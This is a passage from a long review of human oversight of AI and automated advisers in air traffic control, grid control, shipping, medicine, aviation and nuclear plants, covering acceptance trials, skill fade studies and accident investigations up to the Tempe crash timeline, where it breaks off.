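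Because the grades depend on expert judgement, the NATS trial also measured how closely instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 scenarios, some run by agents and others by human trainees. The mean Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means two instructors rank the runs in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Instructors marked agents about as consistently as they marked trainees, so the method seems no less suitable for agents. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, and a rank correlation does not show whether one instructor is stricter than another, which matters when a single perceived safety error can sharply lower a grade.

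The trial used a real examination, but the researchers left out communication and human factors, two of the six areas in which trainees are graded. The agents sent instructions through a software interface and never had to deal with a misheard call or a pilot's request. The researchers also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Neither agent was a learned model, so the trial did not test for errors that come from training data. Nobody worked alongside the agents, so it measured only the agents' competence, not joint performance.

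### Which advice controllers accept

A competent agent is of little use if controllers reject its advice. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst suspected that controllers reject advice partly because software solves conflicts differently from the way they would. They tested this in a European project called MUFASA. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment with 16 professional controllers, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the details.

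In the experiment, controllers first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they met the same conflicts in disguised form, with advice they believed was automated. All of the advice was replayed human solutions, and no AI system was involved. Half came from the controller's own earlier solutions and half from a colleague's, which were different but also safe. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and afterwards reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

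Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of the advice in their own style and 56.6 per cent of the rest, out of 512 pieces in total. They also answered about a second faster when the advice was in their style. The result supports the researchers' idea, but controllers still rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time.

The effect of traffic may matter more for safety. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advice in busy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic, a difference almost as large as the effect of style. Westin suggested that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. This did no harm in the experiment, because every suggestion resolved the conflict and the controllers had been told that it would. If the adviser sometimes made mistakes, controllers might be least likely to check its advice in busy traffic.

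The simulation was also simpler than real air traffic control, with no wind and every aircraft at the same altitude, and it ran at four times normal speed. For some advice, the system acted only if the controller accepted it (management by consent). For the rest, it acted unless the controller rejected it in time (management by exception). The choice between the two made no detectable difference, probably because controllers nearly always answered before the time ran out.

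Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why people had rejected their own solutions in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The nine trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of advice in their own style and 66.7 per cent of other advice, a difference of only two suggestions, which was not statistically significant. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions regardless of style, and some later said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. A high acceptance rate in a control room's records could therefore reflect politeness or convenience as much as trust.

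The follow-up also found that a controller's "own style" is hard to define. Seven of the 14 controllers always turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four always turned it in front, and three did both. But controllers who were consistent on this could still vary in which aircraft they chose or which way they turned it. A system that copied the wrong feature would give advice that seemed unfamiliar to its user. This may explain why controllers rejected some of the replays in the first experiment.

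A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller received advice matched to their own preferences, advice based on the group's solutions, and advice from a reinforcement-learning system that sought the best solution without copying anyone. The team had too little data to train reliable personal models, so it built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions.

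Matching the advice to the individual controller had mixed effects. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice and changed its planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed more with both the personal and the group advice than with the optimised advice. The optimised system aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. In general, controllers responded better to optimised advice when its separation was closer to the one they usually left.

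In MAHALO, controllers could take the advice as given, adjust it slightly or change it more substantially. The researchers compared these responses by rank and did not report acceptance as a percentage. Only the Swedish controllers had a button for rejecting the advice outright. The MAHALO results therefore can't be compared with the 75 per cent acceptance rate from the earlier experiment.

The project also varied how much information the display showed about the advice. More information had no overall effect on acceptance, and in some conditions it made controllers respond less favourably to the advice. When the display showed the intended separation, controllers could more easily notice that they would have chosen a different one. Westin and colleagues argued that transparency should help people make an informed decision, whether or not they accept the advice. On that view, lower acceptance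 can be a good result if controllers are rejecting advice that should be rejected.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the findings into design guidelines. They recommend that the system take account of a controller's preferences where no solution is clearly best, but not simply imitate the controller. This seems sensible, since an adviser that copies its user also copies the user's mistakes and cannot offer a second opinion. They also advise showing recommendations before the controller decides what to do. That may save time, but evidence from other fields supports asking people to make their own judgement first.

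Their conclusion that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing is harder to accept, because controllers need some way of knowing whether it is. Westin had warned in his thesis that personalised systems can affect trust regardless of how well they perform. Neither project reported a test with deliberately unsafe advice, so it is still unknown whether a familiar style makes such advice harder to reject. A few hours in a simulator also cannot measure how controllers build trust in a tool over years of work.

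### Congestion advice for grid operators

Grid operators often have hours to consider advice. One of their main problems is congestion, when more power is due to flow through a line or transformer than it can safely carry. Operators can relieve it by switching connections inside substations, which sends the power along other routes. A large grid has too many possible combinations for anyone to try them all, so computer search is an obvious aid.

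TenneT, the transmission system operator that runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, has put a tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool proposes several ways to prevent congestion up to 24 hours ahead. A control room operator compares their effects on the grid, chooses one and arranges the switching. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission system operator's control room.

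Its developers argue that giving operators a set of options, with evidence for and against each, makes them less likely to rely too much or too little on the AI. This is plausible, because an operator who has to choose between strategies can't simply press "accept". But an operator in a hurry could still take the option that looks best in the summary table, and operators can't consider options that the search failed to find.

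*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with all eight of TenneT's senior operators. Each worked through 11 steps with the tool in the control room. Four completed every step unaided, two needed help only towards the end, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a step, and the average score was 90 out of 100. The operators' trust, measured by questionnaire, was 69.2 out of 100.

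Three of the eight then used the tool more freely while the researchers recorded them. They rated it 91.7 out of 100 for usability and 0.0 for workload. These scores deserve little weight, because the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the first session. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were far easier than a difficult shift. The three operators followed almost exactly the sequence of steps the designers had expected, which is good evidence that the display is clear, though an operator who suspected an error might need to depart from that sequence.

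The trial showed that operators could use the tool, but it did not compare their decisions with and without the tool. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledged that they had not included cases where the AI gave a poorer solution. A useful next trial would give operators a forecast where the best-looking strategy overloads a line that the summary table does not show. The researchers could then count how many operators opened the detailed view and found the problem.

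The time operators have for such checks depends on how far ahead they are planning. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked in two control-room sessions. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but the weather forecasts disagree, so it is too early to commit to a plan. Close to real time, the problem is clear, but they must act quickly. Operators can therefore examine advice most carefully when the forecasts behind it are least certain, and a check made the day before may no longer be valid when they operate a switch.

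Koster and colleagues observed that GridOptions gives advice in one direction only. Operators cannot tell it to keep a certain substation unchanged and search again. The researchers proposed a design that would let operators set such limits. It would search quickly for one plan in an emergency and more broadly when planning a day ahead. This might keep operators more involved in forming the plan, which theory suggests would help their awareness. The researchers did not test the design against the existing tool.

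GridOptions is also a test case for AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that includes researchers from TenneT and the French grid operator RTE. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Antoine Marot of RTE and others for an AI agent that warns the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its next actions. The warning would give the operator time to understand the situation before taking over, but only if the agent's confidence fell when its actions were likely to be poor.

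The project has prepared more demanding tests than the TenneT trial. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. It describes how to measure operators' workload and trust but reports no results from operators. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) present a platform that connects a grid simulator to an operator interface and an assistant trained by reinforcement learning. If the researchers disrupt the assistant itself while operators are relying on it, they could measure the joint performance of operators and assistant, which earlier trials left out.

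### What control rooms were using by 2026

Adoption is further along in grid control than in air traffic control, where software still mostly just provides information. In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues reported that no operational system in the world automated controllers' decisions. The tools in use predicted flight paths and pointed out possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. The closest exception was ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. ARGOS relies on hand-designed methods and was not yet in service.

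A newer display does help controllers find a solution. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) report in *Solution space path planning* that the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a tool called LORD in 2024. It marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft into conflict and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. LORD grew out of the kind of display used in the MUFASA experiment, but the specific advice tested alongside that display has not reached a working control room. Zou and colleagues judged in July 2026 that methods based on machine learning were still far from ready, partly because they are hard to certify under aviation rules and hard for controllers to understand.

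As an advisory system, GridOptions goes a step further than LORD. But it is an optimisation tool that searches for good and varied plans, so its use at TenneT is not evidence that operators can supervise a learned model. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory developed GridMind, an assistant that lets grid operators ask a large language model questions. Established engineering software does the calculations, and the system verifies the results before displaying them. Argonne reports consistently correct results on standard grid models with several language models. This design removes the language model's own arithmetic as a source of error. An operator could still receive a correct answer to the wrong question, and tests on grid models alone cannot establish how often a busy operator would notice.

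## Studies of operators at work and of skills lost over time

Trials of advisory software with air traffic controllers and grid operators have usually lasted a few hours or days. Operators who use a tool on every shift learn its faults from experience and from one another, and over the years they may lose the ability to work without it. To study these changes, researchers have to observe and question people at work or follow their performance over a long period.

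### How controllers learn when to trust a tool

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report an observational study of British air traffic control. They watched controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulator sessions. They also talked to 12 controllers, usually for about an hour, and to instructors at a national training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents for air traffic control.

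Controllers work in "watches", groups that follow the same shift pattern. Members of a watch get to know one another's skills, and one controller thought the whole system worked better when they had this knowledge.

Controllers learn about their tools in much the same way. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill was in picking out the real ones. Another thought the tool was right 90 per cent of the time but was wary of it in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before." They pass on tips to each other, and different watches use the same equipment differently.

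Procter and Rouncefield describe this trust as having contours, because it varies with the situation. They conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable, as long as controllers recognise where it is unreliable. This describes calibrated trust well and suggests that a crew builds it together. But the study relied on controllers' own accounts of dismissing false alerts and did not measure how often they dismissed real ones.

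If the tool were a learned model, an update could make this knowledge outdated. Suppose a conflict detector produces 50 real and 50 false alerts in a busy sector, and controllers learn to discount its alerts there. If an update then cuts the false alerts to five, a controller who still discounts the alerts will mostly be discounting real conflicts.

Controllers would also be slow to notice some changes for the worse. If an update doubled the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, someone would have to check about 2,300 outputs from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 20 outputs a shift, this would take 115 shifts with each version. Developers could shorten the process by running both versions on the same recorded traffic and showing controllers the cases where the outputs differ.

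### Asking seafarers whether they trust an assistant

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed seafarers about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. They recruited students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy in Belgium. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift.

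Participants looked at chart and ship-tracking images of two encounters, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They also saw a recommendation from the assistant, with scores for how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it. The researchers had prepared these recommendations themselves, and all were correct.

Participants generally disagreed with negative statements about the assistant, such as that it was deceptive, but were neutral about positive ones. Their trust was about the same in both encounters and did not differ significantly with age or experience, although some of the groups were very small. Many thought the assistant could save time or give young officers confidence. They also worried about faulty sensors, jammed satellite navigation and officers no longer learning to judge traffic for themselves.

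The researchers had difficulty measuring these attitudes. Answers to the general trust questionnaire were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.9 (alpha approaches 1 when people's answers to different items rise and fall together). But alpha was only about 0.6 for eight items about the assistant's explanations and usefulness. Further analysis suggested that these items measured three different things, so a single total score would be hard to interpret.

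Two of the eight items ran in the opposite direction to the rest, so the researchers reversed their scores. One asked whether participants would override the assistant if they disagreed with it. Participants who were willing to do so therefore received a less favourable score, although someone with calibrated trust should be willing to override a wrong recommendation.

The survey also could not show how much participants would rely on the assistant. They seldom reported changing their plans after seeing its advice, but both their original plans and the advice were mostly right. Jirak and colleagues acknowledged that still images may have been too unrealistic and suggested using videos or demonstrations. Surveys of nuclear or chemical plant operators about AI advice appear to be scarce, so it is uncertain whether those operators share the seafarers' views.

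### Doctors who sometimes work without AI

The loss of judgement that the seafarers worried about is a form of skill fade, the decline of an ability that people no longer practise. Bainbridge predicted the same problem for process operators. Much of the direct evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Hospitals record the results, so researchers can calculate the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

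*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The system marked suspected growths on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

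In unassisted examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after AI arrived. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even without any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the time of year could have affected the result.

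Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, which makes a change in age or sex a less likely explanation. But the researchers did not know the reason for more than a third of the examinations, so they could not fully account for changes in the kind of patient examined.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, a smaller share than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. An earlier randomised trial of the same device had reported a relative improvement of about 20 per cent, which would have raised the original rate to about 34 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because regular exposure to it had made doctors worse in the unassisted examinations used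 for comparison. A caseload with fewer adenomas would also explain the result, because it would lower detection both with and without AI.

Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unassisted examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. A plant that measures unaided performance only after installing an AI adviser could therefore mistake a decline in that performance for a benefit of the system.

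Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, the problem was mainly attention, and might disappear once doctors stopped expecting help.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

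| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so any effect may be temporary. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall to about 23 per cent. AI had not improved their detection, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, they had little reason to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their normal improvement could have hidden a loss.

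*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, but general improvement over the three years could again have hidden some loss. The colonoscopy studies give plants a reason to monitor unassisted performance, but they do not establish that AI causes skill fade.

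### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different systems switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots could still control the aircraft reasonably well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with the main flying aids off. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, which tracks the route and sets up each stage, only one pilot finished without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing.

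The researchers also secretly disabled a warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or prevent the consequences. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not check the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times.

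Diagnostic skills therefore seem easier to lose than manual control skills. This is worrying for control rooms because an AI adviser takes over some of the diagnosis, even when the operator still moves every control.

Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent when flying without the main aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. The evidence for this is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots, and easily distracted people might perform worse whatever their history with automation. The researchers also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

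*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that long-haul crews flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul crews, who get more practice at landing. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues' results on manual control were more reassuring, probably because they counted only large deviations, while *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within safe limits.

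### Keeping skills in practice

Simulator training is the common remedy with the best evidence. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, some practised the procedure again, some were tested on it, some rehearsed it mentally or on paper, and some did nothing. All repeated the task in the third week. Every kind of refresher reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them most. The experiment shows that repetition helps beginners over a fortnight, but it doesn't show how often an experienced operator needs it.

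There is less evidence from industry. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one of their two field studies, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork skills through a game at their workplace. They rated the game well, and it showed some potential to counteract skill fade. Both trials were small but promising, though trainees have had little time to lose skills by supervising automation.

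*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) analysed 457 reports on skills with a physical component. It found that people who did not use a skill lost half of their initial gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator who is out of practice might therefore still act quickly after becoming noticeably less accurate. The figures also give a rough idea of how often people need to practise.

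A crew can log many simulator hours and still go a long time without practising a particular fault. If a crew trains every six weeks and covers ten faults per session from a list of 100, it will practise each fault about once every 14 months. Related faults share many skills, so the crew will keep some of what it needs between sessions, but a list of completed sessions would be a poor guide to what it had forgotten.

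Variety in training matters too. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures.

AI may make varied training easier to produce. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports an October 2026 agreement between Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, a simulator company. The planned software would let instructors create scenarios by describing them in ordinary language, write performance summaries and explain the plant's physics. Nuclearn separately plans to use simulator data for operator decision support. The companies have not yet announced results. If the decision-support tool and the training depend on the same simulator, an error in its physics could make the tool's advice wrong and also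 mislead the operators meant to check it.

Scheduled manual operation is the second common remedy. *Flying the Needles* found a link between recent practice and accuracy, which supports this remedy indirectly, but it matters which tasks people do by hand. In the 747 experiment, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot but kept the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough to keep the pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp. In a plant, closing a valve by hand on an AI system's advice gives no practice at diagnosis. Operators would need to work through some faults without the advice, usually in a simulator, because mistakes during manual practice could upset a live plant.

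The Polish study suggests that scheduled manual work alone may not preserve skills. Its doctors regularly worked with the AI switched off, but their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, regular unassisted work did not prevent it.

Rotation has the least direct evidence. *Flying the Needles* recommends that pilots alternate between long-haul and short-haul flights, or change fleets more often, but did not test either arrangement. Plant operators could also alternate between supervising automation and work that involves more start-ups, testing or manual control. Moving between plants to do this would be difficult for reactor operators whose licences cover only one, and frequent moves could leave operators less familiar with each plant.

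### Smaller crews and remote reactors

New reactors could make practice more important and harder to arrange. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), two human factors specialists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expect operators to perform few manual actions during normal operation. Operators controlling several reactors from a distant site could not hear or feel a machine running badly, so they would depend entirely on their displays. They might also act on the wrong reactor.

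Smaller crews have fewer colleagues who can share what they have learned about a tool, and they find it harder to release someone for a day in the simulator. Morrow and Hughes Green also warn that lean staffing can strain an organisation's knowledge, and that vendors, rather than the company operating the reactor, may run the training. A vendor may know the design best but have less experience of how the reactor behaves at a particular site.

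Supervising several reactors could give operators more experience with real upsets. If each reactor has a serious upset every two years and an operator is on shift a fifth of the time, an operator with one reactor will meet an upset about once in ten years, while an operator with eight will meet one about every 15 months. However, two upsets may happen at the same time, and automation may handle most upsets before the operator has learned much from them.

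How much practice operators need also depends on what the plant requires of them in an accident. New US rules distinguish reactors that can handle accidents without operator action from those that need it. A smaller crew with little manual practice is easier to justify at the first kind of reactor, provided the safety analysis is right that it can manage unaided. For a reactor that depends on operator action, the staffing plan should include time for training as well as enough people to cover each shift.

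### Linking observations at work with experiments

Observing operators at work can reveal habits that an experimenter would not think to test, such as two crews treating the same warning differently. But an observer cannot safely make an AI adviser fail during a real shift. Plants could combine observation and experiment by asking operators which of the adviser's outputs they distrust, then testing those operators in a simulator with correct and incorrect examples of those outputs.

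Surveys cannot replace such tests, because an operator may report little trust in a system and still follow its advice when busy. Records of which advice operators accept are better evidence of reliance, but they can show whether that reliance was justified only if someone later determines which advice was correct.

Slow changes in skill take much more data to detect. Suppose unaided crews diagnose 95 per cent of simulated faults correctly when a plant introduces an adviser, and that figure later falls to 90 per cent. The plant would need about 435 scored diagnoses from before the fall and another 435 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Six crews each making ten scored diagnoses a year would take more than seven years to produce each set.

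Several plants could get an answer sooner by pooling their results. They could also introduce the adviser at different times, in random order, and test how well crews diagnose faults without it throughout. If crews got worse only after their own plant introduced the adviser, that would be much stronger evidence of skill fade than the Polish study provided. A change in training or staffing would be a likely cause if crews got worse at every plant at once.

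## What accident investigations show about people and automation

Accident investigators can study how people act in real emergencies, whereas experiments cannot reproduce the shock of one or put anyone's life at risk. Investigators can often reconstruct events to the second from recorder data and radio traffic. Of the first four accidents described below, only the most recent involved a perception system trained on data, but an AI adviser in a control room could contribute to problems similar to those in all four.

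### Three Mile Island: a misleading light and too many alarms

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at one of the Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. Within seconds a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again after about 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

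The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that a valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. The operators soon cut their flow sharply because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They had learned in training not to let this tank fill completely. A high level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water, but with a valve stuck open at the top of the tank, the level could rise while the reactor was losing water.

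More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The pipe beyond the relief valve was unusually hot, a sign that the valve was still open, but the operators attributed the heat to a leak they already knew about. They did not close a backup valve until about two hours and twenty minutes into the accident. Some 32,000 gallons, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes alone, and part of the core eventually melted.

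Other investigations had called operator error the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained why they had turned it down. It found that their training had left them unprepared and that faulty equipment had contributed to their confusion. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling when the pressuriser level rose. That reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and its crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Because both crews made the same mistake, their training and displays are a more likely explanation than individual carelessness.

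An AI adviser might have made the same mistake if it had treated the signal to close as the valve's actual position. To avoid that mistake, it would have had to compare the signal with the falling pressure and the hot pipe. Filtering the alarms could have helped, as it seemed to in the formaldehyde experiment, but a filter set to ignore the pipe temperature because of a known leak would have hidden one of the best clues.

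### Überlingen: opposite instructions from a machine and a controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

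Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
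| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |

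The two aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and they collided at 34,890. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

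The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions, because they did not appear on his screen. He saw the Tupolev begin to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and turned to another workstation to deal with a delayed Airbus. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger just over two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

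One passage in the Tupolev crew's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction, but another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had not practised using the system in a simulator. The BFU suggested that the pilot in command may have trusted the controller more than TCAS, or may not have realised that the Boeing crew would receive the opposite instruction. It could not establish whether either explanation was true.

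The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, and that controllers automatically receive its instructions. A plant that introduces an AI adviser also needs a rule for what operators should do when the adviser contradicts a supervisor or procedure, and the whole crew should be able to see its advice. But the plant should not simply copy the rule for pilots, because TCAS has one narrow task and, in the BFU's judgement, the crew has no better basis for a decision once it issues an instruction. A learned adviser that covers many kinds of fault would need much stronger evidence to justify the same priority.

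### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

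The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, traced the next 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The copilot flying the aircraft took over immediately and raised the nose. After 11 seconds his colleague said they had lost the speed readings. The colleague read out system messages in a disorganised way and asked him several times to descend. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again about half a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft had climbed and lost a lot of speed.

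A stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the copilot kept raising it. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

At about that moment the warning stopped because the recorded speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. About half a minute later the copilot lowered the nose. The speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action appeared to cause the problem. An AI adviser could mislead operators in the same way if it stopped showing an alert when it lost valid data. It should instead show that it can no longer assess the danger.

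The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the BEA as attributing the copilot's excessive control movements to shock at the autopilot's disconnection. The BEA also described how a crew can suffer a "momentary but profound loss of comprehension", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). All three pilots had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but practising a known failure had evidently not prepared them for this one. Similarly, the Boeing 747 pilots in the earlier experiment gained little from practising familiar instrument faults. The BEA recommended more training in handling aircraft at high altitude and in working as a crew in unexpected situations.

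The aircraft was flying level when the autopilot disconnected, and keeping roughly the same nose angle and thrust would have given the crew time to think. Designers of automated plant controls could give operators a similar safe starting point at handover, such as holding the controls steady while they check the instruments. Holding them steady would not be safe for every fault, so designers would have to establish which faults it was safe for.

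### Tempe: a system that kept changing its classification

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced how the system had interpreted the scene.

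| Seconds before impact | What the system took her to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns, a vehicle and an unknown object | By turns, nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
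| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

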